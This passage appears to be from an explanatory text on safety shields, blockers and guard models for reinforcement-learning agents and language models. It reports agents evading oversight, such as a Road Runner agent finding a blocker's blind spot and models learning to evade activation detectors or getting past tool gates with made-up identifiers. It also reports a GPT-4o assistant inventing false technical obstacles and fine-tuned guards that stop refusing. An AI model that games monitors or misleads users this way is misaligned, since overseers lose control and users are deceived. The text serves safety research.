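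A designer can get both cases right by storing a different action in each. If the software stores the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it, the stumbling becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, the software should store the executed action. This requires the designer to know in advance which changes are legitimate corrections and which are damage. It also works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't help with the supervisor who runs simulations.

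Leike and colleagues had found that this record-keeping detail matters in practice. Their version of Rainbow, an algorithm descended from Q-learning, ignored the off switch only after they changed the software to store executed actions. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. They attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about another (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores corrections.

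Steering away from corrections isn't always bad. The four-legged robots that Wu and colleagues trained seem to have avoided corrections by playing in a way that rarely needed them. It is dangerous in states where the agent avoids corrections because nobody is checking it.

### Road Runner and Pong

The theory covers how learners respond to corrections, but not what happens when a correction is missed. If a shield lets a forbidden action through, even a Q-learning agent will learn the action's reward and may repeat it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports a failure of this kind in an Atari game.

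The researchers defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. A person watched an agent learn for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network, the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set the blocker's threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which produced more false positives.

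In Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote, and the researchers counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. Agents have a reason to die there, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of level 1, where they score more than on level 2. The blocker prevented most deaths until about 16 million frames into training, when the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed there because that position looked unlike the others. The agent was still gaining points by dying on level 1, but now in a place where the blocker didn't prevent it, much as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

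The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from about 2,000 to about 100 per million frames, compared with about 5,000 without oversight. Agents had found different gaps in an even earlier blocker, so the final version may well have had others.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the blocker prevented this every time. It also worked for agents with other designs and learning algorithms, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A blocker for Space Invaders, where agents were not allowed to shoot their own defences, also had no failures.

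#### Why the results differed

The forbidden zone in Pong depends on little more than the height of the paddle, and a blocker learned it from 120 labelled catastrophes. Deaths in Road Runner can happen in many positions, some of them rare in the training data. But 20 minutes of corrections cut those deaths twentyfold, so much of the failure probably came from bad labels rather than any deeper limit on what a blocker can learn.

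The games also differ in what the agent gains by getting past the blocker. In Road Runner, getting past it raised the score, so training reinforced whatever worked. Ordinary Pong gives no points for entering the forbidden zone. The zone-seeking agent had received its special reward earlier, in a modified game, so it probably tried hard to enter the zone but earned nothing extra for finding a way in. The Pong result is therefore good evidence that a simple blocker withstands many attempts, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a long search by an agent rewarded for getting through. The experiments didn't vary these factors separately, so they can't show which mattered most.

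An agent may also keep proposing forbidden actions without exploiting anything. After mastering the game, the Pong agent kept attempting about 1.2 catastrophes per 100 episodes. The rate fell to 0.3 when the researchers stopped the agent's learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about a mistake after it stops making that mistake. The researchers also trained agents by having a person block their catastrophic actions at first, then only penalising those actions. In Pong, these agents kept causing catastrophes for the same reason.

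Repairing a blocker takes more human time as the agent improves, because fewer frames show the behaviour the blocker has to learn to recognise. Once the Pong agent mostly avoided the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 contained an attempt to enter it. At 0.8 seconds of human attention per frame, collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days.

### Evidence from language models

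Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without explaining the goals. In the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on a hidden measure of safe behaviour, but its reasoning showed that it had entered the interruption cell because it mistook the cell for an item to collect. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored badly on the hidden measure, but they also earned little visible reward, so their low scores aren't evidence that they resisted interruption. All the models did well on the whisky task.

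The researchers also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the tasks. In one, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to always avoid it. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden measure. After training, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden one. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a finer-grained training signal did not solve the problem.

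Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which lets them find a rewarding strategy so quickly that training reinforces it before they try the safe one. The Road Runner agent needed millions of frames to find its gap, while a language model may find an obvious shortcut almost at once. However, these shortcuts exploited flaws in the reward, not in a shield, and the team didn't train any model on the off-switch task.

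*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained language models against detectors that read their activations, and the models learned to evade some kinds of detector but not others. A detector used as a training target is therefore less reliable evidence about the trained model.

Blocked requests can change an agent's behaviour even without further training. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) made GPT-4o act as a bank's assistant while software blocked the customer's requests, such as one to see a bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then forbade the assistant's honest responses one by one, such as stepping out of its role or taking back an earlier statement.

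In 360 turns with the honest responses still available, the assistant invented no technical faults, but it revealed information from its instructions 62 times. When most of those responses were blocked, it invented obstacles in 6 of 8 sessions of 60 turns each. In one case it blamed a delayed hand-off to a billing module that its instructions never mentioned. The assistant stayed within the block, which didn't cover false statements.

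The study used one model and few sessions, and in the strictest condition the instructions contained fragments of error messages that the model completed. It still suggests an easy precaution for tool-call gates: let the agent tell the user that it isn't allowed to do something. Sah and Sah's tests are a clearer case of agents exploiting a gap in a gate, which they got through with made-up user identifiers, although there is no evidence that training had taught them to look for gaps.

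### Which case does current training resemble?

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Çağatan and Zhao used a common one called GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and compares their total rewards. Because its training signal comes from total reward, GRPO looks most like direct reward maximisation, the case with both incentives. A2C, another policy-gradient method, learned to disable the off switch. Leike and colleagues describe such methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

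The resemblance may be misleading, however. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safe to interrupt. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a task where the correction reverses the agent's preferences, so the agent mostly executes the actions to which its policy gives the lowest probability. The three actions earn rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning kept choosing the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the correction nor adapted to it successfully. Langlois and Everitt did not determine how REINFORCE behaves in general.

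How a constraint enters the training data may matter as much as the algorithm. When a gate blocks a tool call, the transcript usually keeps the agent's call, followed by an error message. Training then treats the gate as part of the environment, so even Q-learning would take it into account. Under constrained decoding, the text contains only permitted tokens, with no sign that the mask removed anything. If a developer adds an output filter after training, the model gets no feedback from it, so training can't have taught the model to get past that particular filter, though users can still search for its gaps.

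The theory gives some reason to expect that an agent trained with a gate in place and rewarded for finishing tasks will find gaps in the gate and favour routes with less supervision, but it doesn't predict how strong this tendency will be. The proofs describe unlimited training on small, finite tasks, whereas a language model starts with a lot of knowledge and may settle on the first strategy that works. Developers can check for the problem by measuring harm independently of the gate, as Saunders and colleagues did when they counted deaths, because the gate's own log would show only a falling number of interventions.

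## How do projected systems behave in unfamiliar conditions?

A robot may learn its job in one warehouse and then work in another with different shelf positions and a more slippery floor. Researchers call a situation off-distribution if it is unlike the ones the policy trained in or the ones the designer built the constraint for.

Whether the shield keeps the robot safe in unfamiliar conditions depends on whether the shield's own assumptions still hold. If the shelves have moved but the shield still detects them correctly, the change is unfamiliar only to the policy, and the shield should keep the robot safe. If the floor makes the robot take longer to stop than the shield's model allows, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

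### What to count

A test in the new warehouse should count both violations of the constraint and failures inside the permitted set, such as freezing, moving back and forth without progress, or not finishing the job. If it counted only violations, a robot that never moved would pass. Suppose the robot attempts 100 deliveries. It drives too fast near a person on one of them, and on 12 others its shield stops it before it finishes. The robot obeys the constraint on 99 deliveries but completes only 87 of those.

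The intervention rate is as ambiguous here as it is during training, because it rises both when the policy makes more mistakes in the new building and when the shield starts to reject safe actions.

The experiments that follow can't be combined into a general failure rate because some researchers count collisions per trip, while others count unsafe time steps or responses to harmful prompts, and each team decides how far to change the conditions. Even a single figure can be hard to interpret. If a robot breaks its rule on 2 per cent of the steps in a 1,000-step trip, it may have made one mistake lasting 20 steps or 20 mistakes lasting one step each.

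### Moved obstacles

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars to drive along a curved road with stationary pedestrians on it. Their filter corrects only the steering, using a control barrier function based on a simplified, two-wheeled model of a car. After training, they shifted the pedestrians at random, typically by a metre or two, and ran 200 test drives for each combination in the table. The table gives the share of drives in which the car hit a pedestrian, before and after the shift.

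| How the car trained | Tested without the filter | Tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 99.5% → 79.5% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% → 34% | 0% → 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

Without the filter, the car that had learned to avoid pedestrians by itself hit them four times as often when they stood in new places. The new positions did not affect the filter, because it uses each pedestrian's measured distance and direction. No collisions in 200 drives is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the few collisions with the filter active to differences between the two-wheeled model and the simulated car.

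The filter also made the car hit the kerb more often, which would not show up in a count of pedestrian collisions. By the end of training, the car trained with the filter hit the kerb 30 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the car trained among pedestrians without it. Steering away from a pedestrian often means steering towards the side of the road, and the filter's constraint did not include the kerb.

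### Why a safe agent can get stuck

A shield guarantees that a system stays out of forbidden states, but not that it makes progress on its task. The shield's corrections can also take a policy into situations that were absent from its training. Removing a shield can have the same effect, as with the robots that collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once they had to act without theirs.

Small corrections can add up and take a system outside the conditions it was trained in. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, and its shield turns it 1 degree away from a wall ten times a second. If the policy never steers back, after three seconds the robot points 30 degrees away from its planned direction and is about three-quarters of a metre off its route. A policy trained only on that route may then propose worse actions, which need more corrections.

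A single correction can also repeat forever. Suppose a robot on a grid earns 50 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every step. During training, the goal was three moves to the right of cell A, so moving right from A was worth 50 − 3 = 47. The only other move, up to cell B, began a five-move route worth 45.

Now someone puts a box to the right of A. The robot proposes to move right, and the shield makes it stay still instead. The robot is still in A, and its policy depends only on the cell it is in, so it proposes to move right again. After 100 steps it has lost 100 points without breaking the rule.

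Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observed a deadlock in a small gridworld. They trained an agent with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning in which the agent also builds a model of its surroundings and practises in it. They then placed a row of obstacles across the agent's best route. The agent hit an obstacle when it had no shield, and never reached the goal when a shield replaced its unsafe moves with a stop.

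#### Planning around the shield

Their own shield checks whether the policy is about to propose something unsafe. If so, it copies the agent's action values for the nearby cells and simulates moves there, including the shield's corrections. In the example, the simulated robot proposes to move right, stays in A and loses 1, so the value of moving right falls from 47 to 46. (This ignores discounting and lets each simulated move replace the old value completely.) Two more simulated moves bring it down to 44. Moving up has a value of 45, so the real robot moves up.

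But this may only turn the deadlock into an oscillation. Suppose a second box stands to the right of B, and the way round leads further up, through cell C. Under the old values, going back down to A is worth 46, because A used to be three moves from the goal, while going up to C is worth only 44. If the shield corrects the values only for the robot's current cell, the robot goes down to A, is blocked, goes back up to B, and repeats this endlessly. If the shield also corrects the values for neighbouring cells, the simulation shows that A is a dead end, and the robot continues to C.

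The experiments showed the same pattern, and the agent went round in a loop when the shield corrected values only for the current cell. When the shield looked one step further, the agent reached the goal in an average of 6 per cent more steps than the shortest route, and when it looked two steps further, 5 per cent more. The remaining detours came from occasional random safe moves, which Jin and colleagues keep so that the agent can eventually escape any loop that the shield doesn't look far enough ahead to detect. Each step took 1.15 seconds when the shield looked one step further and 1.76 seconds when it looked two.

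In another gridworld, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The shield that stopped the agent did best, because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. The predictive shield was 5 to 6 per cent slower than the best possible route. An agent retrained in the new world was 35 per cent slower, because it had learned to take the long way round. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the long way would have been better, but the stopping shield would have kept the agent waiting.

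The predictive shield works on a temporary copy of the action values, so the agent still prefers the gate once it opens. But the shield plans as if obstacles don't move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either gridworld. A shield that had to avoid all 25 would leave few routes open.

### Changed physics

A shield's model of the machine stays correct when an obstacle moves, but becomes wrong when weight or friction changes. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much harder such changes make the task. They trained policies for a simulated robot with six existing safe-learning algorithms and varied the physics in every episode. Compared with fixed physics, total return fell by about a third and the total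 violation score more than doubled, even though the policies received the true values of the physical parameters.

Their own shield doesn't need the true values. It predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum,

*b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*g*ₖ,

where each *g* is a small network, trained beforehand, that takes the current state and action as input. While the robot is running, the software chooses the weights *b* that best fit its most recent movements. On a slippery floor the weights change, and the predictions change with them, without any retraining. On 200 episodes with unfamiliar physics, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those of models that received the true values.

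#### How conformal prediction widens the margin

The predictions are still sometimes wrong, so the shield adds a safety margin. It sets the margin by conformal prediction, which uses the model's own past errors to estimate how large the next one could be. The method sorts *n* past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

(*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

where δ is the failure rate that the designer accepts. With 100 errors and a δ of 2 per cent, the formula gives 98.98, so the method takes the 99th. Call this error Γ. If the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it will be no larger than Γ at least 98 per cent of the time.

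If the robot has to stay at least a distance *d* from every obstacle, the shield allows an action only if the predicted distance is more than *d* + 2Γ. Γ is doubled because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong. If *d* is 30 centimetres and Γ is 4 centimetres on an ordinary floor, the predicted distance must be more than 38 centimetres. On a slippery floor, Γ grows to 10 centimetres, so the predicted distance must be more than 50 centimetres.

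The wider margin protects the robot but can also make it freeze. If we ignore the robot's own width, it needs a gap of a little over 76 centimetres on the ordinary floor and more than 100 on the slippery floor, so the shield will let it through a 90-centimetre gap only on the ordinary floor.

The 98 per cent figure depends on the errors being exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, so Kwon and colleagues keep the physics fixed within each episode. They also spend the first 100 steps collecting errors, and the margin does not protect the robot during that time. If the robot drove from dry concrete onto ice halfway through an episode, the errors on concrete would be a poor guide to those on ice. Adaptive versions of the method adjust Γ as new errors arrive, but they can react to the ice only after the predictions have started to fail.

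Γ may be too small even if the physics doesn't change. If predictions are less accurate near obstacles, and most of the recorded errors come from open space, Γ will be too small near obstacles, where the robot needs it.

The shield may also find that no action it sampled leaves a large enough margin, in which case it executes the one with the largest predicted margin. The paper's upper limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps is therefore δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the failure rate the designer chose and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes. If δ is 2 per cent and ε is 5 per cent, the limit is 6.9 per cent, over three times δ.

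#### Results

Kwon and colleagues tested two types of robot on four tasks, such as reaching a target or pushing an object. During training, they multiplied gravity, damping and density by random factors between 0.25 and 1.75. In the tests, the factors were between 0.1 and 0.25 or between 1.75 and 2.5, and most tasks had extra obstacles.

The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky actions, had low violation rates and high returns across these tests. Standard methods tended to achieve only one of these, even though they received the true physical values. A preliminary check triggered the shield on 6 to 23 per cent of steps, depending on the robot and the task. The method also outperformed a standard algorithm on a simulated running robot with 14 altered properties, including friction and limb length.

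The gains were uneven at the end of training, in episodes where the physics varied less than in the tests. In one task, where the simpler robot drove in circles, adding the method to a standard algorithm cut the share of unsafe steps from 13.4 to 2.4 per cent, but the return fell from 30.9 to 27.3. In another, where a car drove to a target, the share of unsafe steps rose from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent and the return rose from 15.9 to 16.9. Results also varied considerably between runs.

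Some violations remain even with this shield. Kwon and colleagues warn that trusting its probabilities in extreme conditions that its training data barely cover could give people false confidence.

### Inputs in another language

Even a question in Swahili can be an unfamiliar condition for a language model. Lu and colleagues set the floor for activation capping using English text, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* measures how poorly that floor fits other languages.

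Researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same 50 questions in English and 30 other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Burmese and Swahili, and averaged its activations for each language. The English average lay above the English floor, and the other 30 lay below it. Languages with less text on the web tended to lie further below. The correlation between a language's share of web pages and its position along the English direction was 0.83. The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

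Suppose the floor is 20 and the model's ordinary activations average 21 in English and 14 in another language. The floor would leave an average English activation unchanged but raise an average one in the other language by 6, even for an ordinary request such as a recipe. It would therefore constantly alter the model's normal state in that language, while in English it would mainly affect unusual states.

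The cap might make the model safer in a language with low average activations, because these lie nearer the role-playing end of the direction. Harmful answers in languages with little web text also lay closer to the model's ordinary state than harmful answers in widely used languages. A smaller shift was therefore enough to produce them, and the cap would work against that shift. But it might also make ordinary answers worse. The study measured where the activations lay but didn't test the cap, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

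The Assistant direction also differs between languages. Its similarity to the English direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97. Languages with a larger share of the web generally matched English more closely, but Chinese scored only 0.62 despite its large share.

These differences had only a small effect on harmful answers. The researchers combined 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages with a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. The model gave useful help with 51 per cent of them, and a strong push towards the Assistant end reduced this to 23 per cent. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one lowered the rate by a further 1.8 percentage points when the push was gentle, but made no clear difference when it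 was stronger. For this model, a misplaced floor seems to be a bigger problem than a slightly wrong direction.

A developer could set a separate floor for each language, but the data needed are weakest in the languages where the floor is least accurate. Lu and colleagues' method relies on answers in which the model fully adopts a role. The model did this in 82 per cent of role-play answers in widely used languages, compared with 38 per cent in the languages with the least web text. The researchers also relied on machine translation that no native speaker had checked.

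### A guard model that changes

A constraint can change if it is itself a trained model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) studies guard models, the classifiers that filter inputs and outputs. A company might fine-tune its guard on medical or legal text to suit a product. The researchers fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from a general dataset of instructions and answers.

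Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard went from 7 refusals to 1, while LlamaGuard went from 1 to 3. Hossain and colleagues also measured the distance between each guard's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. That distance fell from 12.2 to zero in Granite Guardian, by 19 per cent in LlamaGuard and by 28 per cent in WildGuard.

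The refusal test is weak because it used only 20 prompts and searched the outputs for key phrases. LlamaGuard refused only once before any fine-tuning, which suggests that searching for key phrases is a poor way to score a model whose job is to output a label. Granite Guardian's result is too large to be chance, but a distance of exactly zero after fewer than 200 training steps is so extreme that it could reflect a failed training run. Someone would need to repeat the experiment to find out.

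The evidence for WildGuard is better because the team also tested it on four standard collections of harmful prompts, with another guard model as the judge. Fine-tuning raised the share of successful attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent, with increases on all four collections.

The team then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the activations along directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Granite Guardian now refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and the share of successful attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6 per cent, below its level before fine-tuning. These tests used only harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The figures therefore don't show whether the repaired guards also block more harmless requests.

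A damaged guard model can be hard to notice in use. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian produced only off-topic text, with no refusals or helpful answers. If the surrounding software blocks a prompt only when it receives a clear refusal, every prompt will pass and the intervention rate will fall to zero. The operator may then conclude that the attacks have stopped. The operator could detect the problem by running the same labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts after every update.

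### Choosing a response

Retraining the policy with the shield in place works best if the new conditions are known and likely to last. In the gridworld with new obstacles, the retrained agent found the shortest route, but in the gridworld with the gate, it learned a detour that soon became unnecessary. Retraining also takes time and can't correct a shield whose model is wrong. Its benefits may be specific to the new setting, as with the policies that were safe in teams of three but collided in teams of sixteen.

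A wider margin can compensate for a somewhat inaccurate model, and the robot can apply it immediately. But it makes deadlock more likely and doesn't prevent harms that the constraint leaves out, such as hitting the kerb.

The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar conditions and hand control to a person. Some warning signs are easy to measure. The shield can track whether its prediction errors are growing, software can identify the language of a prompt, and a counter can raise an alarm when a policy makes the same blocked proposal several times in a row. A learned detector is less dependable because it may fail on the inputs it is meant to flag, as the blocker in Road Runner apparently did. Many of its alarms may also be false, as with output filters, and here a person has to deal with each one.

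A handover also takes time. A driver might need five seconds to look up and take control, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time, so it needs a safe fallback until the driver takes over. An agent that has proposed a refund can usually wait for an answer.
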